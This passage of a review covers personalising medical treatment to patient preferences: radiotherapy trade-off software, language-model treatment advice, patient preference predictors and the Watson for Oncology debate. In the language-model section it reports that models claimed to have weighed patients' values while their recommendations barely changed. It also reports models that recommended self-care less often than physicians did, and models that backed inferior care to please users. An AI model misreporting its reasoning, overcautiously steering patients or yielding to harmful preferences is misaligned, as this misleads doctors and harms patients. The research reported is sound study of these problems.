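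Some related work involves patients more directly. Weppler, Quon and colleagues (2021), in *Patient-Reported Outcomes-Guided Adaptive Radiation Therapy for Head and Neck Cancer*, used questionnaires from 155 patients to find out which symptoms replanning during treatment might improve most. *Developing an automatic decision‐assistance tool to choose proton/photon radiotherapy* presents a deep-learning tool that shows men with prostate cancer the predicted complication risks, doses and costs of each treatment. Patients can weigh the risks themselves, but they can choose between only two plans, and the software has already set the trade-offs within each.

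### Moving between Pareto-optimal plans

Plans X and Y are Pareto-optimal if no other plan matches either one on one side effect and beats it on the other. Multicriteria software calculates a set of such plans in advance, usually by minimising the cost function with many different weights, and gives the user a slider for each goal. When the user moves a slider, the software blends the stored plans and immediately shows the new dose. Blending works because doses add up, so combining half the intensity of each beamlet in X with half its intensity in Y gives every voxel a dose midway between the two plans. The risks will be only roughly midway, because the risk of complications does not rise in a straight line with dose.

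A hospital can also rank its goals instead of exploring the trade-offs between them. In Craft's example, the software first maximises tumour control within the dose limit for the spinal cord and reaches 98%. It then lowers the dose to the lungs as far as it can while keeping tumour control at 97% or more. Allowing tumour control to fall by one percentage point is a judgement about how much healthier lungs matter, made before anyone has seen how far the lung dose would fall in return.

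Craft considers the physician most qualified to navigate the trade-offs, but also says that choosing between more tumour control and fewer complications depends on the patient's preferences. In practice, physicians often do not navigate the trade-offs either. In the standard process that Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017) describe in *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, planners explore the trade-offs and physicians give a final yes or no.

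In one study, physicians used the sliders to make new plans for 22 past patients, 10 with prostate cancer and 12 with brain tumours. Compared with the plans the patients had received, the physicians' prostate plans exposed less of the rectum and bladder to a high dose but covered less of the target area. Their brain plans allowed a higher maximum dose to the brainstem. All the plans were clinically acceptable, so the patient's balance of risks depended partly on which staff member moved the sliders.

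Two weeks later, the physicians compared the plans without knowing which were their own. They preferred the planners' version in 12 cases and their own in 5, and had no preference in the other 5. With so few cases this could be chance, but it suggests that even a doctor's choice of trade-off on a screen may not reflect a settled judgement.

No patients took part, and the software was hardly suitable for them. The brain cases had 15 sliders on average, most labelled with doses to organs. *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners* proposes sliders based on complication models, which would replace many dose goals with a few risks. A patient would probably understand a slider that trades dry mouth against trouble swallowing.

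Multicriteria software can also learn from past plans. In *Probabilistic Pareto plan generation for semiautomated multicriteria radiation therapy treatment planning*, Zhang, Bokrantz and Olsson (2021) use machine-learned predictions to set the range of plans, and the user then chooses a plan within it. The user still decides the final weighting, but a patient with unusual preferences might want a plan outside the range.

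### Choosing a plan by its utilities

*A decision aid for intensity-modulated radiation-therapy plan selection in prostate cancer* (Smith, Doctor and colleagues, 2009) describes a more direct way to choose among such plans. For each plan, a network of linked probabilities predicts tumour control and damage to the bladder and rectum. A second model simulates patients year by year to estimate their average QALYs, and the plan with the highest average ranks first.

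The team intended the aid to include the patient's preferences, but took the utilities from published studies and not from the man about to be treated (*Novel Decision Aid for IMRT Treatment Plans Generated Using Multiobjective Optimization*, conference abstract, Smith, Doctor and colleagues, 2008). The 2016 version used three sets of utilities to represent different attitudes. The table gives its results, in quality-adjusted years, for a 60-year-old man at intermediate risk who could have radiation to the prostate alone or to the whole pelvis. Doctors disagree about how often pelvic radiation cures hidden cancer in the lymph nodes, so the team tried two cure rates.

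| Attitude | Prostate only | Whole pelvis, 65% cure rate | Whole pelvis, 20% cure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly averse to complications | 12.0 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Average | 12.3 | 12.6 | 12.1 |
| Longest life at any cost | 12.5 | 13.1 | 12.7 |

In the model, the larger treatment is the better choice for a man who wants the longest life, but not for one who strongly dislikes complications, whichever doctors' estimate of the cure rate is right. For an average man, the choice depends on the cure rate. Preferences can therefore change the choice, but a clinic would have to measure a particular man's utilities to use the model for him.

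*A personalized decision aid for prostate cancer shared decision making* describes software that records how much each side effect matters to a patient and the highest probability of it that he would accept. The software uses these preferences to score the available treatments, mainly types of radiation. It compares treatments but does not shape the radiation dose within any of them.

Mishra, Thayer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Patient preferences for reducing bowel adverse events following prostate radiotherapy* that researchers have done little to measure how patients compare the side effects of radiation. They showed 174 men with prostate cancer sets of five bowel problems and asked which would bother them most and least. A common questionnaire weights the five problems equally, at 20% each, but the men's answers implied weights of 29.5% for losing control of the bowels and 13.4%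 for more frequent bowel movements.

Using these percentages in a cost function would be risky. A problem scored 100 when a man chose it as the most bothersome, 0 when he chose it as the least, and 50 otherwise. The scores show the order in which the men ranked the problems, but not how much extra risk of one they would accept to avoid another. They are also averages across the men. To find a patient's *k*, a clinician would do better to describe plans X and Y, ask which he prefers, and then change the risks until the patient has no preference.

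### Are the differences too small to matter?

A sceptic could say that the plans differ by less than the error in the complication models, so that fitting them to a patient's preferences is false precision. The 2016 study gives this some support. Its optimiser produced ten Pareto-optimal plans, and for an intermediate-risk man with average utilities they ranged only from 12.6 to 12.7 quality-adjusted years, a difference of about five weeks. (For a high-risk man the range was 10.6 to 11.6.)

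The models are imprecise. Given one patient who developed dry mouth and one who did not, the Dutch model assigns the higher risk to the patient who developed it 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Langendijk and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficients are uncertain, partly because they come from patients treated with photons, and that some patients recover after the six-month assessment.

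If a model overstates the risk of dry mouth by ten points for both X and Y, the difference between the plans is unchanged and so is the tie point. An error in the slope matters more because it changes that difference. If the true difference in dry mouth is half of what the model predicts, the tie point falls from 1.25 to about 0.63. If the difference in trouble swallowing is half as large, it rises to 2.5. In either case, a patient with *k* = 3 should still have X and a patient with *k* = 0.5 should still have Y. For patients in between, the clinician should admit that the models are not enough to decide between the plans.

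The choice between two plans can matter to individual patients even when the plans are nearly tied for the average patient. X and Y are equally good at *k* = 1.25, but at *k* = 3 the expected harm is 0.80 with X and 1.01 with Y, a difference equivalent to 21 percentage points of dry mouth. Plans that score almost the same at average utilities may therefore be the ones where patient preferences should decide. Imprecise models don't justify fixed weights, because the planner has to deliver some plan, and fixed weights rely on the same dose goals and the same uncertain biology.

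Asking patients about their preferences is a waste of time when the plans carry nearly the same risks. A clinic with ten minutes to spare could better use them to discuss larger choices, such as whether to treat the whole pelvis. In the 2016 model, a man who is strongly averse to complications loses between 0.6 and 1.0 quality-adjusted life years if he receives whole-pelvis treatment. For that estimate, the team assumed that pelvic radiation raises the likelihood of complications by 8% in each organ, but had no definitive data to support the figure.

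## Language models that give treatment advice

A radiotherapy planner's cost function is a formula that somebody wrote and others can inspect. A general-purpose language model has no such formula for treatment, but its advice still favours some outcomes over others. Researchers have started to find out which ones by changing what they tell a model about the patient and checking whether the advice changes.

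### Where the values come from

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) discusses a 14-year-old boy whose height has always been at the 10th percentile for his age. His growth hormone peaks at 8 ng/L in a stimulation test, which is below normal in the United States (above 10) but normal in many other countries (above 7). He has no known cause of short stature. Two years of daily injections might make him slightly taller or do nothing, and they carry a small risk of side effects. The boy might think a possible 2 cm is worth the trouble, while his doctor might not, and the insurer would have to pay.

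The team gave this case to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and told it to answer as the treating doctor, as the insurance company and as the boy's parents. It assessed the risks and benefits differently depending on the role, although the medical facts were identical.

Without an assigned role, a model gives a default answer that depends on its training. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text they select, much of it from the internet. If most of the medical writing in that collection treats longer survival as success, the model's answers will presumably do the same. Developers then hire people to write good answers for the model to imitate and to rank the answers it produces. About 40 contractors did this for InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and the developers adjust the language model so that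 its answers score higher.

The reward measures how much the raters liked an answer, not how well a treatment suits a patient. Whoever builds a product on the model can also add instructions. For example, an insurer could tell its chatbot to consider cost, and patients might never see that instruction.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares models with physicians on decisions such as whether a patient can manage at home. Several models recommended self-care much less often than the physicians did. One explanation in the article is that developers optimise models for general helpfulness and harmlessness, not for clinical trade-offs. This is plausible, since few raters would mark down an answer for suggesting a visit to the doctor, but the comparison does not test it.

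### Telling a model what the patient wants

A patient's stated preference ought to override a language model's default advice. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested whether it does, using two short case descriptions based on American care workers' notes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

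Each of the two cases had 13 versions. One stated no preference, and the other 12 each added a statement such as "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller." The statements came in opposing pairs on risk, quality versus length of life, cost, natural versus conventional treatment, autonomy, and the burden of treatment. Four models answered each version once, for a total of 104 trials. Every answer had to include a recommendation and the model's own rating, from 1 to 5, of how aggressive that recommendation was.

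Basu's value sensitivity index is the change in this rating, in either direction, divided by the largest possible change:

|rating with the statement − rating without it| / 4

A recommendation that goes from 3 to 2 scores 0.25. The directional concordance rate is the share of statements for which the rating moved the way Basu predicted, for example down for a patient who wants the safest option. It covers only eight of the 12 statements, because the other four, on autonomy and burden, should affect the number of options or the complexity of the plan instead.

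| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Mean sensitivity index | Statements with the predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.156 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.177 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.130 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.274 | 8 of 8 |

The models also had to report whether they had acknowledged the patient's values. They answered yes in every readable trial with a stated preference, although the ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Basu describes this as a form of misalignment, because a claim to have considered the patient's values may reassure a doctor when the recommendation has hardly changed. (The article twice gives the average change as 3% to 7% of the maximum. Its own index values of 0.13 to 0.27 mean 13% to 27%, so the smaller figures seem to come from dividing by four twice.)

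The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The instructions told the models to take stated preferences into account, so a "yes" in that field means little. The mean index includes the four statements that Basu did not expect to change the rating. The index averaged 0.31 for statements about risk and 0.28 for statements about quality of life. Also, when a rating starts at 2, it can fall by only one point, so a request for gentler treatment cannot score above 0.25.

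It is also unclear how much the advice should have changed. Someone with chest discomfort may need the same heart tests whether or not they prefer natural remedies, but the concordance rate counts an unchanged rating as a failure. A better experiment would use cases where clinicians had already agreed that the preference should change the treatment.

The default ratings suggest that a patient who states no preference could get more aggressive advice from one model than from another. But the models rated themselves, and no clinician checked whether a 3.5 from GPT-5.2 means more aggressive treatment than a 2.0 from Claude. Basu calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one with 20 to 30 cases, repeated runs and a panel of clinicians. Such results could eventually be used in "Values In the Model" labels, a proposed way to disclose a model's default values.

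Basu also tried six changes to the instructions, using GPT-5.2 and the chest discomfort case. Asking the model to score each treatment against several criteria, or to report its default values first, raised the number of changes in the predicted direction from four of eight to five. Asking it to list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the sensitivity index. Giving it worked examples, or asking what it would recommend to a patient with opposite values, increased the index but not the number of changes in the predicted direction. None of the improvements was statistically significant. The sixth method sent the recommendation to a second "ethics auditor" prompt, but the auditor's comments were not used to revise the recommendation, so this method could not have helped.

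### Inferring values from choices

Researchers can avoid self-ratings by looking only at what a model chooses. In *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) built VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 dilemmas, each with two options that a reasonable doctor might recommend. One is whether to hold a patient in hospital against their will during a psychiatric emergency. A language model drafted the cases, and two physicians reviewed each one. The team gave the cases to 12 models and, in the latest version of the study, to 25 physicians.

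Each option has a tag for each of four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. The tag is +1 if the option promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting the second option's tags from the first's gives a difference Δ for each principle, and the team assumes that

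log-odds of choosing the first option = *w*_A Δ_A + *w*_B Δ_B + *w*_N Δ_N + *w*_J Δ_J

where the *w*s are the weights that the person or model gives to the four principles. Suppose the first option respects a patient's refusal of treatment (+1 for autonomy, −1 for beneficence) and the second overrides it (−1 and +1). The differences are then 2 and −2. With a weight of 0.5 on autonomy and 0.2 on beneficence, the log-odds are 0.6, so the model should choose the first option about 65% of the time. The team works in the opposite direction, starting from the choices in all 50 cases and finding the weights that fit them best.

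Another formula converts the weights into shares that add up to 100% and magnifies the differences between them. If autonomy has a weight of 0.5 and each of the other principles has 0.2, autonomy's share is 51% and the others get 16% each.

The physicians often disagreed. A standard measure of disagreement is entropy,

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the proportion who choose the first option. It is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly. In the study's first version, which had 20 physicians, the median was 0.881, equivalent to a split of 14 to 6. Each model answered every case ten times, at a setting that allows its answers to vary, and 11 of the 12 had a median entropy of zero. In at least half the cases, these models gave the same recommendation all ten times.

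This comparison sets one model's repeated answers against the answers of many people. A single physician would presumably also be fairly consistent, and nobody would want a model to choose treatment at random. Chandak and colleagues are more worried about scale. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can ask another doctor, but if a health service adopts a single model, all its patients get advice based on the same priorities.

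For an individual patient, it matters more whether the recommendation changes when the patient's values do. The team tested three models on this by rewriting the sentences about values in each case. When only the wording was different, fewer than 9% of recommendations changed, compared with 3% when the team reran the original cases. When the new sentences reversed the values, 23% changed. Some of the unchanged recommendations may still have been correct, because other facts in a case can determine which treatment is best. Physicians' answers to the reversed cases would help to show how many.

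The models usually mentioned the principles on both sides before recommending one option. As in Basu's experiment, the values they mentioned did not necessarily affect the recommendation.

To judge whether a model's priorities were unusual, the team measured how far its four shares were from those of the physicians as a group, and compared this with how far each physician's shares were from those of their colleagues. Eight of the 12 models fell within the physicians' range. GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro were further away than 95% of the physicians. Autonomy's share was 6.1% to 12.8% in these four models, compared with 43.7% for the physicians.

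The first version named three such models, not including Kimi K2, and called their low weight on autonomy alarming. For the latest version, physicians tagged the cases again, and the team recalculated the weights from the same choices. The models closest to the physicians and those furthest from them stayed the same, but only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle, and only two kept all four principles in the same order. The evidence that GPT-5.2 differs from these physicians is therefore stronger than the evidence that autonomy is the reason.

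The physicians were American volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals. OpenAI paid for part of the research, although its model was among the outliers. Agreeing with physicians is also a limited goal, because doctors can be poor judges of what their own patients want, as the urologists' estimates showed.

### Low or high blood sugar

People with type 1 diabetes decide every day how to balance two risks. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar enough to cause confusion or fainting within minutes, while years of high blood sugar can damage the eyes and kidneys. In a related study, *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial models which of two invented glucose records showed better control, and used the answers from many such pairs to rank all the records.

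The researchers checked the rankings against the Glycemia Risk Index, a formula that predicts how experts would rate a record. According to *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes*, the index's developers fitted it to the rankings that 330 clinicians gave to 225 patients' records, not to the patients' later health. Newer models agreed with the index better than older ones. But high average agreement concealed a difference that appeared when the researchers varied the records slightly. Some models weighted mildly low or mildly high readings differently from the index.

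Even if agreement were perfect, the same weights would apply to every patient. But a lorry driver who lives alone may fear low blood sugar most, while someone with early eye damage may worry more about high readings.

### Giving in to a preference

A model that takes preferences into account may give them too much weight. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tests whether models come to support inferior care because the user prefers it. One experiment uses 112 cases about the care of older people to test whether the same kind of preference has a different effect when it comes from the patient than when it comes from a caregiver. The researchers found no clear difference for any model except Kimi K2.5, which agreed with the inferior action more readily when the patient asked for it.

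A model's response should often depend on who is speaking. A patient who understands the options has the right to refuse the treatment that experts rate highest, but a daughter has no right to refuse it for her mother because she finds it inconvenient. The lack of a clear difference in 112 cases doesn't prove that the models treat both speakers alike, but it gives no sign that most of them can tell these situations apart.

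*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) notes that comparatively little research has examined how language models handle medical decisions that depend on ethical trade-offs. All the experiments described so far used written cases or invented data, not patients deciding about their own treatment. Real patients may state their wishes vaguely, contradict themselves or change their minds after hearing the answer. The results may also soon be out of date, and Chandak and colleagues say that their profiles apply only to the model versions they tested. Kohane (2025), in *The Human Values Project*, calls for an international effort to collect clinical decisions from the public as well as from professionals, which would at least allow models to be compared with something other than physicians' choices.

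### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

Some patients cannot state a preference. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, describe a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stopped and who has been in a persistent vegetative state for six months. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue.

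In many countries, relatives deciding for a patient who cannot must choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that this decision should be followed. Software could help only with predicting what the patient would have decided.

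In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, software that would use a public survey about hypothetical illnesses and link the answers to facts such as age, sex and religion. If most young women with S's background would refuse tube feeding, the software would predict that she would too. Critics objected that even if such predictions are usually accurate, they fail to respect S as an individual because they ignore her own values and reasons.

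Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalised version, the P4. Developers would further train a language model on material by or about one person, such as emails, social media posts, health records, past treatment decisions and answers to questionnaires. The P4 would predict which treatment the person would want, how sure they would be and how much they would want their family involved. For S, it might predict that she would want feeding to continue even though most women like her would not.

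### How accurate are the relatives and the software?

The P4 can be useful even if it is imperfect, because relatives often guess wrong about what patients want. Researchers usually test relatives' accuracy by asking patients what they would want in an imagined situation and asking the relatives to predict the answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes an analysis of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates (the people who decide for them). *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71% across studies of imagined brain disease and similar conditions, ranging from 33% to 100%. Earp and colleagues say that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best.

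*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody had completed and formally tested a full P4 by April 2026. It cites a prototype by Starke and colleagues that used somewhat different methods and predicted preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy. Starke and colleagues consider this at least as good as typical surrogates.

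Such percentages are hard to compare. If 80 of 100 people would refuse a ventilator after a severe stroke, software that predicts "refuse" for everybody is 80% accurate but wrong about all 20 who would want one, the people for whom a personalised predictor is needed. A fair test would compare the software and the relatives on the same patients and situations, and separately measure how often each recognised an unusual wish.

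In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 workshop participants trained an AI agent to speak for them in future medical decisions, and the study reported 86.7% agreement with it. This result is encouraging for a first prototype, but agreeing with an agent in a workshop is quite different from having it decide about one's own life support.

No one can check a prediction about a patient like S, because she cannot confirm it and, if she recovered, the illness might have changed her views. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that the best available substitute is to test the software on healthy people's answers about imagined illnesses. But *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. Old emails could accurately record what such a patient used to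 want but may no longer want. Relatives who rely on old conversations have the same problem.

### Objections to predicting

Critics also doubt that language models are stable enough to predict what a patient would want. The politeness or wording of a question can alter a model's answer, so two doctors might get different predictions for the same patient. Earp and colleagues reply that better prompting may reduce this and that humans are sensitive to wording too. This is true, but a family can ask the patient's sister why she thinks the patient would refuse treatment and judge her reasons. A model can also give reasons, but those may not be what produced its prediction.

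*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* proposes software that finds what the patient said instead of predicting what she would want. If S once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live on a feeding tube, her family can read the message and needs no prediction. If she wrote nothing relevant, the P4 has to extrapolate from, say, her shopping history and her opinions on other subjects, and it is much less clear that the answer reflects her own values. The case for a P4 is strongest between these extremes, when many small pieces of evidence point the same way and nobody has time to read them all. Even then, the P4 could show the family that evidence along with its prediction.

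In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using preference predictors. The other five said they would not use one because they had decided based on what was best for the patient, not what the patient would have chosen. Many wanted surrogates to control how the predictions were used. Some feared that hospitals would use them to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities. The fear about cost is reasonable because a hospital can save a lot of money by acting on a prediction that a patient would refuse treatment, and the patient cannot contradict the prediction.

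*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* favours digital tools that help people make their own choices over tools that guess what they would choose. The P4 could help in this way by drafting a person's advance directive (written instructions for future care) while the person can still read and correct it, a suggestion Earp and colleagues mention. The draft could also prompt a family discussion about care. In a 1994 study by Sulmasy, surrogates who had already discussed the patient's preferences were on average 29% more accurate in predicting them.

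## Shared decision-making when an algorithm recommends

Most patients can speak for themselves, and most treatment software advises a doctor who will talk to them. If the software's ranking of treatments ignores what the patient wants, the doctor and patient might correct it in conversation. Philosophers have debated whether this is good enough, mostly with one product in mind, and a few experiments have since examined how doctors respond to software recommendations.

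### What Watson for Oncology ranked

IBM built Watson for Oncology with specialists from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020) describes how it worked. The software took the patient's age, sex, test results, other illnesses and type and stage of cancer from the medical record, and the doctor checked them. It then listed possible treatments, marking recommended ones green, those worth considering amber and those not recommended red. Each treatment came with links to published studies, and the doctor could look up its toxic effects. Hospitals could adapt the list to local guidelines and the drugs they had.

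The order of the list was based on statistics for disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer coming back. A treatment that delays relapse does well on this measure even if it leaves the patient exhausted or doesn't postpone death. The ranking took no account of the patient's own values, though it presumably reflected some of the New York specialists' views about which side effects are worth putting up with, because they trained the system on the treatments they preferred.

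Early studies of Watson measured concordance, meaning how often its suggestions included the treatment that local experts had chosen. Concordance was 96.4% for lung cancer and 81.0% for colon cancer in an Indian study, and 83% overall in a Thai study. Both studies generously counted a match if the experts' choice was in the amber group. IBM helped fund the Indian study, and some IBM employees co-authored the Thai one. South Korean studies found agreement of only about 40%, and the hospitals involved did not adopt Watson. Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen did not adopt it either, partly because of poor agreement in a pilot.

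Di Nucci and colleagues point out that concordance could never show that Watson was better than the experts, because a better system would sometimes have to recommend something different. Concordance is even less informative about patients' preferences. If the doctors and the software both select treatments for the longest remission, they will agree on the wrong treatment for a patient who would rather have a gentler one.

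### McDougall's argument

In *Computer knows best?* (2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall used Watson as an example to argue that this kind of software threatens shared decision-making.

1. Choosing a treatment requires value judgements as well as clinical facts, so the best treatment for one patient may be wrong for another in the same clinical situation.
2. Respect for autonomy requires that the patient's own values determine which option counts as best.
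3. Watson ranks the options by a single value, which is the same for every patient and which neither doctor nor patient is likely to notice.
4. A ranked list does not prompt anyone to discuss values, and it can look as if the computer has worked out the right answer.

Treatment-planning software that leaves out patients' preferences could bring back the paternalism that the medical profession has spent decades trying to move away from, with software instead of doctors deciding what is best for patients.

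McDougall thinks that the patient's values should shape the ranking of treatments from the start. She rejects the alternative of bringing them in afterwards, when the doctor goes through the list with the patient, because she thinks a patient who can only react to a finished list has a smaller part in the decision.

This is the most disputable step. Suppose the doctor explains the green and amber treatments equally well, and the patient picks an amber one because it is less toxic. She ends up with the treatment that a ranking based on her own values would have put first. The order of events matters if the list changes what the doctor explains or what the patient dares to ask for, which experiments could test. McDougall could also say that starting with someone else's values is disrespectful even if it does no harm, but most of the practical worry depends on whether the list influences the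 doctor or the patient.

McDougall's remedy is value-flexible design, in which the ranking changes with the values of the patient concerned. Engineers already used value-sensitive design, in which they consider at every stage of a project what the people affected care about. In practice, they mostly look for values that a community shares, such as privacy. McDougall wanted software that could handle disagreement, and she found a model in urban planning. The designers of a simulation for a bitterly divided city chose not to favour any group's values in advance. Each group could state what mattered to it and see how the plans compared on those terms.

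A medical version might ask the patient about her goals before ranking anything. McDougall saw this as an opportunity as well as a safeguard, because many doctors rarely ask and software could prompt them to. She left open how it would work in a clinic, whether it could adapt as a patient's priorities change during the illness, and what should happen if doctor and patient disagree. The preference-weighted methods in earlier sections partly address the first question.

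### Is it only advice?

*Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, by Di Nucci, makes three objections. The first is that McDougall confuses AI with machine learning. Watson used machine learning to sift more literature than any doctor could read, and Di Nucci thinks that calling this AI makes it sound more threatening than it is. This may be a fair complaint about the tone of the debate, but it doesn't answer McDougall's argument, because a ranking by disease-free survival leaves out the patient's values whatever the software is called.

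He also objects that McDougall underestimates personalised medicine, because software with enough data and computing power could take account of patients' values, and might do so better than overworked oncologists. But this is close to what McDougall was asking for, and the possibility of value-flexible software doesn't justify a product that lacked that flexibility.

His third objection is much stronger. Watson gives advice, and the doctor then makes the decision with the patient. Di Nucci argues that respect for autonomy requires involving the patient in the decision but not in producing the evidence. Doctors have always put pressure on patients by the way they present options, so he finds it odd to start worrying when a computer does it. He also suggests that adding the patient's point of view could make the advice worse, because it would no longer be purely medical and nobody could easily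 tell what had gone into it.

A ranking of treatments is never purely medical. The survival rates after surgery and radiation for cancer of the larynx are medical facts, but "surgery is better" also depends on a judgment that survival matters more than keeping one's voice. Di Nucci is right to distinguish evidence from decisions, but a ranked list is partly a decision. If he wants purely medical advice, he should prefer software that predicts the outcomes of each option without ranking the options.

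He later moved some way in this direction. In the 2020 chapter, Di Nucci and colleagues say that IBM turned a contested goal into the default when it chose disease-free survival. They warn that such choices give an unfair advantage to outcomes that are easy to quantify. They also describe a doctor who answers a patient's doubts with "It's what Watson recommends". That is worse than "It's what I recommend", because the patient can at least argue with the doctor. McDougall replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) that she had never predicted an apocalypse and saw both risks and opportunities.

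To make the dispute more precise, Debrabander and Mertes, in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, borrow the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's distinction between decisional autonomy, which is roughly the ability to decide for good reasons of one's own, and practical autonomy, the ability to act on what one has decided. The way Watson presents its results could affect decisional autonomy. For example, a green label might stop a patient from thinking about the amber options. The way it produces knowledge could affect practical autonomy. A patient may know that she wants to keep working during treatment, but software that has learned only about relapse cannot help her find the treatment that allows it.

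Their most useful suggestion is to treat Watson like a patient decision aid and measure value-congruence, the extent to which patients get the treatment that fits their values. Di Nucci's reply holds up if patients whose doctors use a ranked list do as well on this measure as other patients. If they do worse, calling the list "only advice" is a weak defence.

### Alice, Bob and the granddaughter

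Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue that value-flexible design would not be enough. In their main example, Alice has advanced cancer and months to live, and she wants to be there when her granddaughter is born in six months. Her doctor, Bob, enters her details into an algorithm that maximises QALYs, and it recommends palliative care. Bob would have chosen chemotherapy and cannot explain the algorithm's recommendation, but he recommends palliative care because studies show that patients do better on average when doctors follow the algorithm.

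Knowing what the algorithm maximises does not tell Bob whether to follow or ignore its recommendation, because Alice's wish for more time depends on facts she does not know. She might not want chemotherapy if it would leave her in severe pain, or if she would probably die before the birth anyway. The algorithm may have recommended palliative care because it predicted one of these outcomes, and in that case Alice would agree with the recommendation.

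Suppose that patients like Alice live five months on average with palliative care, at a utility of 0.8, and seven months with chemotherapy, at a utility of 0.5. Palliative care then gives 4.0 quality-adjusted months and chemotherapy 3.5, so the algorithm recommends palliative care. But Alice needs to know her chance of being alive in six months. If it is 30% with palliative care and 60% with chemotherapy, she has a strong reason to choose chemotherapy. If a few patients live much longer than the rest, however, the chance with chemotherapy could be only 35% for the same seven-month average, and she might well prefer to be comfortable.

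Alice could give a value-flexible algorithm her goals through a questionnaire, but Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that any questionnaire would cover enough. It would need questions about births, weddings and everything else that people hope to live for, and few patients would want to spend an appointment filling it in. The answers can also suddenly go out of date, for instance when a patient who wanted no more treatment learns that her daughter is pregnant.

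They add that it is not enough for the software to choose a treatment that fits the patient's values. A doctor who says, "Trust me, I've known you for thirty years, and this is the one for you," may be right, and the patient may have every reason to believe him, but he has still taken the decision away from her. She is entitled to understand why the treatment fits her values.

They propose a second program, probably a language model, that writes an argument for whatever the first one recommends. For Alice, it might write that chemotherapy would add only six months and cause moderate discomfort. Bob checks this against the medical facts. Alice replies that six months is exactly what she wants, and she and Bob choose chemotherapy. Under this proposal, the argument only has to show what a patient would need to care about for the recommendation to be right, even if the first program reached it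 by different reasoning.

This last feature is risky. Suppose the first program recommended palliative care because it correctly detected that Alice would die within three months on either treatment. The second program's plausible argument would then mislead her into spending her last weeks on chemotherapy for nothing. Bob is supposed to catch such mistakes, but he cannot check a pattern that only the first program has found. If the software can predict Alice's chance of reaching the birth under each treatment, Bob should show her those predictions instead. An argument in words would still help where the options differ in many ways and a page of percentages would confuse her.

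### How far advice moves doctors

In this reply, Di Nucci assumes that doctors can consider a recommendation without letting it decide for them. Nagendran and colleagues tested how much suggestions from the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy that learned only from survival, changed what doctors prescribed. They gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 written cases each and asked them to prescribe doses of fluid and vasopressor. In some cases the doctors saw only the patient's details. In others they also saw other doctors' prescriptions, the AI's recommended doses, or those doses with a simple explanation of which facts about the patient had counted most.

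Fluid doses differed from those in the cases without extra information by an average of 90 ml an hour when doctors saw the AI's recommendation, and by 85 ml an hour when they also saw the explanation. For vasopressors, the difference was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both conditions. All of these differences were statistically significant. When doctors saw other doctors' doses, the difference in fluid doses was 70 ml an hour, which could have been chance. The measure counts changes in either direction, so part of the 90 ml is probably ordinary variation between doctors.

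The explanations made no clear difference. Doctors who rated them as useful did not follow the advice more closely, and neither did doctors who were more enthusiastic about AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, consultants rated their likelihood of using such a system at 2.16 on average, and doctors in training at 2.55. A doctor who says "I only treat it as a suggestion" may therefore be sincere and still misjudge how much the system affects their decisions.

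Prescriptions varied more from doctor to doctor when the recommended dose was higher than doctors would otherwise have given, and less when it was lower. A recommendation to give more could therefore make a patient's treatment depend more on which doctor is on duty.

The experiment shows that a recommendation can shift a doctor's decision before any conversation with the patient, and here the recommendation came from a policy optimised only for survival. It does not show that doctors would follow the software against a patient's wishes, because the cases were on paper and no patient could object. It also does not prove that the doctors did anything wrong, since good advice is supposed to change decisions. Nagendran and colleagues also cite a more worrying study of 50 general practitioners, only 10% of whom correctly disagreed when an AI gave them wrong advice about a skin problem.

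### Six ways of using the software

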